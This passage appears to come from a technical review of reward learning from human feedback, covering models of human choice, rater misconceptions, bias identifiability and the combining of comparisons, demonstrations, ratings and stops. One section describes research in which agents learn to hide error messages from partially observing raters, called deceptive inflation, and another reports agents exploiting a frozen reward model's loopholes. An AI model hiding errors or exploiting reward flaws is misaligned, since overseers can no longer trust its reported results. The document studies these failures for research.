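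A more serious error is adding 2 points to the reward for every step. This doesn't affect comparisons of equally long clips, but at the original desk it turns the penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1. Path C then returns +9 and path B only +5, and an arm that could keep moving would never deliver the mug. Knox and colleagues found that partial return performed catastrophically in tasks that can end early unless they corrected for this. Under the regret model, the extra points would change people's answers because they change which decisions are best.

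They also prove that if people judge by regret, an unlimited number of answers about all pairs of clips is enough to find the optimal policies, even if people never make a mistake. There is no such guarantee if people judge by partial return. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, and a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points, but not if it is 9. Someone who judges by partial return and never errs prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing in both cases, so their answers don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret prefers even a losing gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe action when it is 9.

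This guarantee holds only if people can recognise the best decision, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. Learning with the regret model also takes more computation, because the learner has to estimate the best available return from each state for every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues use an approximation to avoid solving the whole planning problem each time.

### Mistaken beliefs about what comes next

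Another weakness of the regret model is that it assumes the person and the learner agree about what will happen after the clip. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the second clip, in which the arm moves away, leaves the arm one step from delivery because of a gap behind a monitor. They see both clips as taking two steps, but think one step remains after the second clip and two remain after the first, so they prefer the second clip 73 percent of the time.

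A learner that knows there is no gap has to explain this preference some other way. Under the regret model, it could conclude that the person assigns 5 points to visiting the place where the second clip ends. The arm would then go there first and take eight steps to deliver the mug instead of four. The person was only wrong about the route and never wanted the arm to visit that place.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use a similar example, in which a person believes that an agent leaving one side of a grid will reappear on the other. They propose scoring each clip by its bootstrapped return,

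$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $V$ is the return that the person expects from the final state, whether or not they are right. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ separately. In the desk example, it can give the place behind the monitor a high $V$ and leave its reward alone, then discard $V$ and plan with its own knowledge of the desk.

They prove that this separation works if some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete futures, and if the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Any pair $r$ and $V$ that fits all the person's choices then contains a reward function that ranks complete futures correctly. The method also recovers a suitable reward if people judge by partial return, because $V$ can be zero everywhere. But a learner that assumes partial return or regret can infer the wrong reward from people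 who judge by bootstrapped return.

Marklund and Van Roy see signs of such anticipation in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, where the learned reward functions assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. In their chess example, a person who only wants to win may often prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. A learner that assumes partial return may infer that the person values capturing queens for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same kind of formula, in which choices depend on both realised and anticipated rewards.

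The proof assumes an unlimited number of observed choices. With limited data, the learner must estimate an extra function, and the computational results show that it can recover the reward efficiently from simulated people with mistaken beliefs. Knox and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle which of the two models is better, because they taught the workers how the grid works, so the workers probably had roughly accurate beliefs about it.

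### Teaching people to fit the model

Designers can try to influence people to choose as the model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how they already choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this on the delivery task. They showed people the partial return or regret of each clip, trained people to calculate it themselves, or only changed the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judgements of partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage judgements of regret.

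| Change | Target model | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the same task | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Training on the same task | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a different task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a different task | Regret | No | Yes |
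| Rewording the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the number worked but isn't practical, because calculating it requires the reward function the learner is trying to find. Training is practical, and it worked on the task people had trained on. On a new task with a spaceship, however, the answers of people trained to calculate regret fitted the regret model no better than those of people without that training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more difficulty concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because people without any special training already fitted the regret model fairly well.

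The training and wording experiments had only 9 or 10 participants per group, and the researchers judged the improvement in the learned rewards from performance curves, without a statistical test. In one case the reward improved even though the answers hadn't moved towards the target model, so better agreement with the model doesn't always explain the improvement. A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. One question was meant to make people consider both the rewards in a clip and where the van ended up, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret.

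Still, people with the same reward in mind answered differently when the question was worded differently, so a learner can't treat the answers as a direct measure of that reward. People may also change their answers on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes went against their own judgements to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. In most language model training, people judge single responses, for which the different models of judgement largely coincide. The differences matter more when people compare longer sequences of actions.

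### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A person can also follow the assumed formula perfectly and still reward bad behaviour because they didn't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees an incomplete record of each trajectory, considers what might have happened, and compares the returns they expect. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, each record stands for a probability distribution over trajectories. If the learner wrongly assumes the rater saw everything, it learns how good each trajectory looks to the rater instead of how good it is.

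Suppose a monitor hides part of the desk from the rater. The arm takes path A behind the monitor, and the other three paths are in full view. The rater sees that the trip took four steps and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that three of them were above the laptop. The rater expects A to return 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × (−4) = −5.8, which looks better than path B at −7. With the learned reward, the arm takes A, whose true return is −10. If the rater thought the chance was above 50 percent, B would look better and the arm would take it.

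Now suppose that path B is the one behind the monitor. A suspicious rater thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the arm spent three steps above the laptop there, which would subtract another 6 points, so the rater estimates B's return at −10 instead of its actual −7. Path C returns −9, and the rater prefers it because all of it is visible and there is no hidden penalty to suspect. The arm therefore learns to take C and scores 2 points lower than it would have on B.

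Lang and colleagues call the first kind of failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They define both using a policy's overestimation $E^+$, the average amount by which its trajectories look better than they are, and its underestimation $E^-$, the average amount by which they look worse. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation and a higher apparent return than a reference policy. It shows overjustification if it has less underestimation and a lower true return than the reference policy.

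If the same trajectory always produces the same record, a short argument shows that one of these failures has to occur whenever training picks the wrong policy. Let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the average apparent return of a policy and $J(\pi)$ its average true return. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

A policy that only appears to be best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than a policy that is best but doesn't appear to be. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the first policy, so the right side must be larger too. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation makes the policy a case of deceptive inflation, because its apparent return is also higher. Less underestimation makes it a case of overjustification, because its true return is also lower.

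Neither failure requires an intention to deceive. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages, so if the second installation fails, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried. A rater who doesn't suspect hidden errors rates the clean log more highly, and the agent learns to hide them. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A rater who takes the missing message to mean that nothing happened teaches the agent to produce long logs, which raters would rather not read.

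Lang and colleagues ran both examples with simulated raters. In the first, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted, and in the second, nearly all the predictions were correct. A learner given the rater's beliefs chose the best policy in three of four test cases, while the standard method failed in all four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the rater's answers did not determine which policy was best.

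A learner that knows the rater's beliefs still can't always infer the returns, because two outcomes that look identical to the rater can have different returns. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. The rater's answers may therefore determine only the average of the two returns, weighted by the rater's beliefs, and the learner might still infer that hiding errors is desirable. If the answers do determine the returns, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in what the learner infers. But designers rarely know those beliefs, and raters don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features that matter.

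### Whether behaviour can reveal both goals and biases

With demonstrations, the learner has to separate what a person wants from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the learner can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ plus a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The learner sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

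For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy. The simplest one ignores the reward and always does what the person did. At the desk, these explanations all predict that the person demonstrates path B:

| Planner | Weights (laptop, person, steps) | Path an arm would take to maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best path | −2, −0.5, −1 | B |
| Picks the worst path | +2, +0.5, +1 | D |
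| Always picks B | Any weights | Any path |

The reward in the second row is the opposite of the intended one, so an arm that maximised it would take the path the person likes least. More demonstrations don't help, because in the next room someone who picks the best path under the intended weights and someone who picks the worst path under the opposite weights would both show path E. A second environment can distinguish two rewards if the learner knows how the person plans, but here the learner doesn't know that either.

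Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is unlikely to yield a realistic account of what they want and how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the person's policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A program that stores the policy and adds a reward of zero is close to that limit. A realistic account is likely to be longer because it describes the person's wants and errors separately.

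Reversing both the reward and how the person acts on it also adds very little to a program's length. A few extra symbols turn a description of a person who is mostly competent at pursuing $R$ into a description of someone equally competent at avoiding what $-R$ rewards. Preferring short programs therefore gives the learner little reason to choose the intended reward over its opposite.

The simplicity argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that makes the realistic account very short. But the need for an outside assumption doesn't depend on the informal part. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's point that facts about what is don't establish what ought to be. A learner needs what they call normative assumptions to help it decide what counts as a goal or a mistake, and observations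 can't supply them.

### Learning biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) accepts this result and asks how few assumptions are enough. Its example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes only random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. If the learner wrongly assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may conclude that they enjoy writing through the night.

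Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This alone doesn't rule out that the person has the opposite reward and always picks the worst path. To make that implausible, they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" models a person's planning with a neural network that takes a map and a reward as inputs and outputs a policy. When the rewards for some tasks are known, the paper first trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward in each new task until the network's output matches the demonstrations. When no rewards are known, it starts from a near-optimal planner and learns the planner and the rewards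 together.

The demonstrators were programs with different biases that moved around small grids. An overconfident one took the shortest route past a large penalty because it underestimated the chance of slipping. A short-sighted one went to the nearest reward even when there was a larger one further away. Learning the planner sometimes recovered rewards better than assuming the wrong bias did. But the network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy hurt the results far more than learning the bias helped them, even when some rewards were known.

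These experiments don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the extra assumptions supply information that the behaviour lacks. They do suggest that a mild assumption, such as that people are usually trying to get what they want, rules out the most absurd explanations. It is harder to distinguish an ordinary bias from an unusual preference. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, learners will need some knowledge of known human biases.

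### When a known bias helps

If the learner knows the bias, it may learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can go towards either of two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the risk.

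Suppose a person can move a mug to one of two places, worth 4 points and 1 point to them. Either move has a 50 percent chance of a spill, in which case the person loses 10 points and gains none for the place. Leaving the mug alone earns 0. Trying for the better place has an expected return of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so a rational person leaves the mug where it is. An optimist who thinks the chance of a spill is only 10 percent expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from the better place and −0.1 from the other. They try for the better place, which reveals that they prefer it to the other.

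The same behaviour misleads a learner that assumes the person knows the true odds. It would infer that the place is worth at least 10 points, because otherwise the attempt would not make sense. An arm acting on this inference would make the attempt itself, with a true expected return of −3. The benefit therefore depends on knowing the bias, which the previous experiments show is hard to learn from behaviour.

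### Which errors in the model do little harm

No model of a person is completely accurate, so it matters which errors in the model a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) show that a learner using the Boltzmann formula for individual actions still finds the optimal policy if the person's most frequent actions in every state are exactly the optimal ones. With unlimited demonstrations, the learner assigns higher values to more frequent actions, so it ranks the optimal actions highest. The person's errors can otherwise follow almost any pattern.

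The result applies to careless mistakes but not to systematic ones, such as those of a person who usually picks the overconfident route. It also applies only to the optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. In the earlier example, a person chooses path B 81 percent of the time and C otherwise. A learner using the Boltzmann formula for whole paths correctly ranks B first, but it infers an enormous laptop penalty to explain why the person never chose the other paths. In another room, the arm would then make absurdly long detours to avoid a single step above a laptop.

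Wrong assumptions about discounting or about how the environment works are more dangerous, and Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models is robust to them. In the earlier three-state example, someone who acts as if the discount factor were 0.5 takes the direct route. On reflection, they might endorse 0.9, which makes the longer route better by 3 points. A learner that assumes 0.9 must infer from their choice that the direct route is better, so an arm planning with the learned reward loses those 3 points on every trip.

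### The wrong options

Freedman and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, showed that a wrong choice set does the most harm when it omits real options and adds a better one the person didn't have. A calculation for the desk example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the arm is stiff again, so the person can guide it only along A or D, and they show A. The learner considers two possibilities, that the person has the intended weights or that they care only about speed, with a weight of −1 per step and nothing else. It starts by giving each a probability of 50 percent.

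With the right choice set and β = 1, the demonstration of A raises the probability of the intended weights to 55 percent. If the learner assumes that the person could have shown any of the four paths, the same demonstration lowers it to 6 percent, because someone with the intended weights would rarely choose A over B, while someone who cares only about speed usually would.

A lower assumed β reduces the error. At β = 0.1, the wrong choice set lowers the probability of the intended weights only to 44 percent, because the learner assigns mistakes a higher probability and updates less on each choice. The error still accumulates, and after ten demonstrations of A the probability of the intended weights falls to 8 percent.

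### Overestimating how reliable people are

A wrong β can cause problems even when the rest of the model is right. Suppose a person has the intended weights but often makes mistakes, with a true β of 0.3. When asked to compare C and D ten times, they prefer C seven times and D three, about what the formula predicts. The learner starts with equal probabilities for the intended and rival weights.

| β assumed by the learner | Probability of the intended weights after ten answers |
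|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.3 (correct) | 82% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.4% |

If the learner underestimates the person's reliability, it learns more slowly but in the right direction. If the learner greatly overestimates that reliability, it almost rules out the correct weights, even though most of the answers support them. Under the intended weights, C is 3 points better than D, so a preference for D looks like a large mistake, while under the rival weights D is only 1 point better, so a preference for C looks like a small one. At a high β, three large mistakes count for more than seven small ones, so the learner favours rewards under which the person's mistakes are small.

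Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. In their tests, overestimating people's rationality greatly harmed the learned rewards. Fitting β to data for each type of input improved learning, even when people's errors were systematic and didn't follow the Boltzmann formula. They also found that comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations when the person acts very poorly, even if β is the same for both.

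Since choices alone can't determine β, fitting it requires a task in which the learner already knows the reward. Shah and colleagues used the same kind of outside information to learn planners. A designer could tell the person how many points each path earns in a practice task and record how often they choose the better one. If they choose the better path 71 percent of the time when it earns 3 more points, β is ln(0.71/0.29)/3, or about 0.3. The practice task has to resemble the real one, since people may choose more carefully when they see a score.

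More recent methods still need such assumptions. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) gives each type of input its own formula, but the ones for comparisons and demonstrations are still Boltzmann formulas with a β. Its formula for emergency stops assumes that a person is more likely to intervene as the agent's poor decisions add up, with older mistakes counting for less. That formula wouldn't fit someone who stops a robot at the first sign of danger, before it has made a poor decision.

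### How people's instructions depart from the model

People also depart from the pragmatic model when they give instructions. The truthfulness of Sumers and colleagues' participants made their words easier to interpret, but the repetition that Lin and colleagues observed can mislead a learner into overestimating how much it has learned if it treats each sentence as a separate choice. Suppose someone with the rival weights says "keep away from the laptop" out of habit whenever they start the arm. With the four sentences and β = 1 used earlier, the first instruction raises the learner's probability for the intended weights from 50 to 65 percent. After five repetitions, the learner is 95 percent confident in weights the person doesn't have. If it had counted the repetitions as one instruction, its confidence would have stayed at 65 percent.

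## Learning from several kinds of data at once

Repeating one kind of input can make a learner assign high probability to the wrong reward, but another kind can often correct the error. With β = 1, if the person who says "keep away from the laptop" out of habit then prefers path D to both A and C, the probability the learner assigns to the intended weights falls from 95 to 16 percent.

Researchers combine these kinds of data in three main ways. They can use them in sequence, usually starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. They can train a separate reward model on each kind and average the outputs. Or they can look for one reward function that explains all the data together, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each kind.

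### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to Christiano and colleagues' training loop. The agent first learns to imitate recorded expert play, and it keeps learning from these recordings while it trains on the reward learned from comparisons.

The experiments covered nine games and hid the score from the agent. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons.

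Combining demonstrations with about 1,000 comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent exploring on its own rarely scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress, and in many pairs neither clip contained any reward. The expert's recordings of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes, whereas 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them.

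In this version, the demonstrations trained the policy but not the reward model. They took the agent to parts of the game where comparisons were worth making, so the results are better evidence that demonstrations improved exploration than that the two kinds of data support each other as evidence about the reward. Ibarz and colleagues also tried training the reward model on the demonstrations. A program paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marked the expert's as better, which added up to 1,000 comparisons without human labelling. This helped in Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Hero, the three games they had chosen because exploration is difficult. It hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall.

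Demonstrations can also lower an agent's score. In Enduro, the expert who gave the demonstrations averaged only 641 points. Agents trained on 6,800 comparisons alone reached about 1,600, while those that also had demonstrations and automatic answers reached about 1,200.

Agents trained on people's answers did about as well as those trained on the program's answers in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive despite good demonstrations. The comparisons also had to continue throughout training. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent learned to exploit the model's loopholes in three games, and its true score collapsed.

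*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, a 2022 robotics article by Erdem Bıyık, Dylan Losey and others, also starts with demonstrations. Baur and colleagues group it with methods that use demonstrations mainly as a starting point and then refine the reward with comparisons. If a learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward, the order of a given set of inputs doesn't affect the final probabilities, because the learner updates them by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order. But the order matters when the learner can choose its next query.

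### Choosing which kind of input to request

Information gain, which can pick the best pair of trajectories to show, can also pick the best kind of input. Jeon and colleagues propose requesting the kind $i$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{R,\,c_i}\left[\log \frac{P(c_i \mid R)}{\sum_{R'} P(c_i \mid R')\, b(R')}\right],$$

where $b$ is the learner's current belief about the reward and $c_i$ is the person's response. The fraction compares the probability of the response under one particular reward with its probability averaged over all the candidates. As with comparisons, the learner can subtract a cost for the person's time, which differs between kinds.

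Suppose the learner at the desk gives the intended and rival weights equal probability, with β = 1. On average, a demonstration then gives 0.05 bits of information, an instruction chosen from the four sentences used earlier gives 0.16 bits, and a comparison of C with D gives 0.41 bits. The demonstration gives so little because both sets of weights favor path B. A learner that considers every possible set of weights should instead request a demonstration first, because with error-free answers a demonstration of B leaves 17 percent of the possible weights, while a comparison leaves 50 percent. Comparisons become more useful once the remaining sets of weights favor the same path.

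Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in eight simulated grids of 25 by 25 squares, where the reward depended on the colour of each square. They used four grids for teaching and four for testing, and averaged the results over 50 true rewards. In each of ten rounds, the learner requested whichever kind of input it expected to narrow the set of feasible rewards more. Demonstrations helped a lot at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons helped more slowly but led to a more precise reward. A learner that could request both had lower regret than one with demonstrations alone, and reached that level in fewer rounds than one with comparisons alone.

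The simulated people never made mistakes. The test also counted each request as one round, although a demonstration usually takes a person longer than a comparison. The rule scored a comparison by the less informative of its possible answers but a demonstration by its average result, which slightly favoured demonstrations. The exact point where the learner switched to comparisons is therefore a poor guide to when to switch with real people.

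### Averaging separately trained reward models

A designer who trains a separate reward model on each kind of data can use whichever method suits that kind. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tried this with six kinds of simulated input:

- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10;
- comparisons of two clips;
- demonstrations;
- corrections, which pair a clip with a better one from the same starting point;
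- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar states and actions;
- comparisons of two such groups.

The researchers used ten environments: six simulated bodies that run, walk, hop or swim, one task for a robot arm, and three driving tasks. Each reward model learned from a dataset built from 10,000 clips or 10,000 groups, and they generated five datasets for each kind.

Every kind of data worked well in some environments. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did better for the swimming robot. Such descriptions would be hard to get from people. A program produced them by clustering thousands of states and actions into groups, then scoring each group using the true reward.

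Metz and colleagues combined the kinds of data by averaging the rewards that the six models predicted at each step. Another version gave more weight to the more certain models. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, agents trained on the averaged rewards did as well as those trained on the best single kind of data. On Walker2d, a walking robot, they did no better than agents trained on a single kind did on average, and sometimes worse.

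One difficulty with averaging reward models is that the arm's choice can depend on the scale of each model's rewards, which the data may never have determined. Suppose one model at the desk has learned the intended weights and another has learned the rival ones. Their average is −1.5 for the laptop, +0.25 for the person and −0.75 for length. In the next room, this gives path E a return of −3 and path F a return of −2.75, so the arm takes F and carries coffee close to the person. Halving all the rival model's rewards doesn't change how that model ranks paths, but the average becomes −1.25 for the laptop, 0 for the person and −0.625 for length. The returns are then −2.5 for E and −3.1 for F, so the arm takes E.

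In an earlier trial on HalfCheetah with five kinds of data, the researchers rescaled each model's rewards before averaging them. Every pair that excluded corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind, and including them lowered the results. A designer without access to the true reward may not know which kind to leave out. In the main experiments, even a close correlation between the learned and true rewards was a poor predictor of the trained agent's performance.

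Even with rescaling, training must pick one reward for each model without using the other data. The intended and rival weights explain a demonstration of B almost equally well. If training on that demonstration picks the rival weights, averaging carries half of the error into the result, even when a person's choice of A over D could have ruled those weights out.

### One reward behind all the inputs

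A learner can avoid settling too early by judging every candidate reward against all the data. Jeon and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent once the reward is fixed, so that the person's errors on one input are unrelated to their errors on another. The probability of all the inputs together is then a product:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid R, \mathcal{C}_i).$$

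Each input keeps its own choice set, grounding and β. Suppose the person at the desk demonstrates B, prefers A to D and says "keep away from the laptop", all with β = 1.

| Input | Probability, intended weights | Probability, rival weights | Odds for the intended weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of B | 84% | 88% | 0.95 to 1 |
| A preferred to D | 88% | 18% | 4.8 to 1 |
| "Keep away from the laptop" | 63% | 35% | 1.8 to 1 |
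| All three | 47% | 5.6% | 8.4 to 1 |

The three inputs raise the probability of the intended weights from even odds to 89 percent. In the next room, the expected loss is 0.4 points for path E and 2.7 for path F, so the arm takes E, whereas it took F after the demonstration alone.

The demonstration adds nothing useful against the only rival in the table, which the comparison rules out, but it does help against other rivals. Someone who cares only about speed, with a weight of −1 per step and nothing else, would demonstrate B just 9 percent of the time. The demonstration therefore favors the intended weights over this candidate by 9.4 to 1, whereas the choice of A over D favors them by only 1.2 to 1.

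A case study by Jeon and colleagues shows this with a simulated robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate sets of weights and used the constraint form, which assumes people make no errors. A designer's hand-written reward worked in two environments but left many candidates that behaved differently in two others. The person then improved one of the robot's trajectories and compared two more. After that, every remaining candidate produced the right path in all four environments. The researchers picked these inputs to illustrate the method, so the example doesn't show how many inputs an ordinary user would need.

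### Ratings and stops

The product is easy to compute by hand for two candidate reward functions. When the reward is a neural network, the learner can't list all the candidates, and some kinds of feedback don't fit the Boltzmann formula. Baur and colleagues designed MAVRL for this case. It learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, using a separate probability model for each.

For ratings, the model places cutpoints along the scale of returns. The person's impression of a trajectory is its return plus some random error, and the rating depends on which two cutpoints the impression falls between. If $\psi_k$ is the upper cutpoint for rating $k$ and $F$ is the logistic function, $F(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, then

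$$P(\text{rating} = k \mid \xi, R) = F(\psi_k - R(\xi)) - F(\psi_{k-1} - R(\xi)).$$

Suppose the person at the desk rates paths as poor, fair or good, with cutpoints at −9.5 and −7.5. Path B has a return of −7, so they call it good 62 percent of the time, fair 30 percent and poor 8 percent. Path A has a return of −10, so they call it good 8 percent of the time, fair 30 percent and poor 62 percent. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from poor to fair can differ in size from the step from fair to good. The learner can estimate the cutpoints along with the reward.

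For stops, the model starts from the regret of each action, $\Delta_R(s_t, a_t)$, the return lost by taking that action instead of the best one available. The probability that the person stops the robot at step τ, if they haven't already, is

$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\tau - t}\, \Delta_R(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

A larger λ describes a less patient person, and a ρ below 1 makes older mistakes count less. The probability of a stop at step τ is $h(\tau)$ times the probability of no stop at any earlier step.

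Suppose the arm commits on its second step to path A, which earns 3 points less than path B, and makes no further mistakes. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the person stops it at that step 78 percent of the time, at the third step 12 percent and at the fourth 3 percent, and lets it finish the remaining 7 percent. A stop in this model means that the robot passed up better actions, whereas in Jeon and colleagues' version it means that halting is better than completing the path. The person here might therefore stop an arm on path A even if they would prefer coffee delivered that way to no coffee at all.

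### Training one reward model on all of them

MAVRL has a single reward network, which Baur and colleagues call an encoder. For each state and action, it outputs a mean and a variance, which together describe a normal distribution over the reward. A second network, $Q$, estimates the return that follows each action, because the formulas for demonstrations and stops need that value. Training repeats these steps:

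1. Draw a batch of inputs of each kind.
2. Sample a reward for every step in the trajectories behind those inputs.
3. Calculate how probable each input is under the sampled rewards, using the formula for its kind.
4. Adjust both networks, and any parameters of the formulas such as cutpoints, to increase the objective.

The objective is

$$\sum_{m} \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(y \mid R, Q)\big] \;-\; \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{TD}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}},$$

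where $m$ runs over the kinds of input, $y$ is an input of that kind, $q$ is the encoder's distribution over rewards and $p$ is the prior. The sum is the logarithm of the product in the previous formula, averaged over the sampled rewards. The middle term penalises distributions that stray far from the prior, which stops the encoder from becoming certain about states where it has little data. The last term keeps the two networks consistent. The reward for a step should equal the value before it minus the discounted value after it, $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$. This consistency term spares the method from solving a whole planning problem for every candidate reward, the main expense of earlier Bayesian methods. On three small grids, training took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for a sampling method that does solve those problems.

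According to Baur and colleagues, the method removes the need to decide by hand how much each kind of input should count. It does remove the explicit weights in front of each term, but the β of a comparison, the β of a demonstration and the λ of a stop have much the same effect. A designer who assumes a higher β for demonstrations gives them more influence on the learned reward. The researchers suggest that a learner could infer these parameters too, but this would require further assumptions because, as noted earlier, choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward.

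### Where combining helps

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL in three grid worlds and three standard control tasks, using only simulated input. In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores 100. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
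| Grid with a sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Combining the kinds of data helped most in the grid with traps, where all four together scored 95.3 and the best single kind scored 78.3. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, and adding the other three kinds lowered this to 93.5. In Acrobot and CartPole, at least one kind was nearly perfect alone, so combining could add little. Baur and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that the combination "reliably beat" each kind alone, but that claim is too strong for these results.

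Joint inference did clearly better than averaging separately trained models. Averaging scored 54.9 in the grid with a cliff, 47.3 in the grid with traps and 59.9 in LunarLander, far below the scores in the table for joint inference from all four kinds of data. In the grid with a sparse reward, averaging scored 94.1, so joint inference had only a small advantage.

The table doesn't show whether the variety or the quantity of data produced the gains. In the grids, the learner with all four kinds received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while the learner with comparisons alone received just 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every combination had the same total number of inputs, 256 in LunarLander and 64 elsewhere. An automatic search chose how to divide that total among the kinds of data.

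| Environment | Best single kind | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

With an equal budget, the gain in the grid with traps disappeared, and all four kinds together did much worse than comparisons alone. Combining two kinds worked well in the other two grids, so variety can help, but spreading 64 inputs over four kinds left too few of each. The standard errors in the grids were often around 10 points, so small differences are unreliable. The search also used the true reward to score each way of dividing the budget, so a designer without that reward would have to guess a good one.

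These results support using whatever input people already provide, since ignoring it saves them no time. They give much less reason to ask someone with limited time for four kinds of input instead of one or two informative ones.

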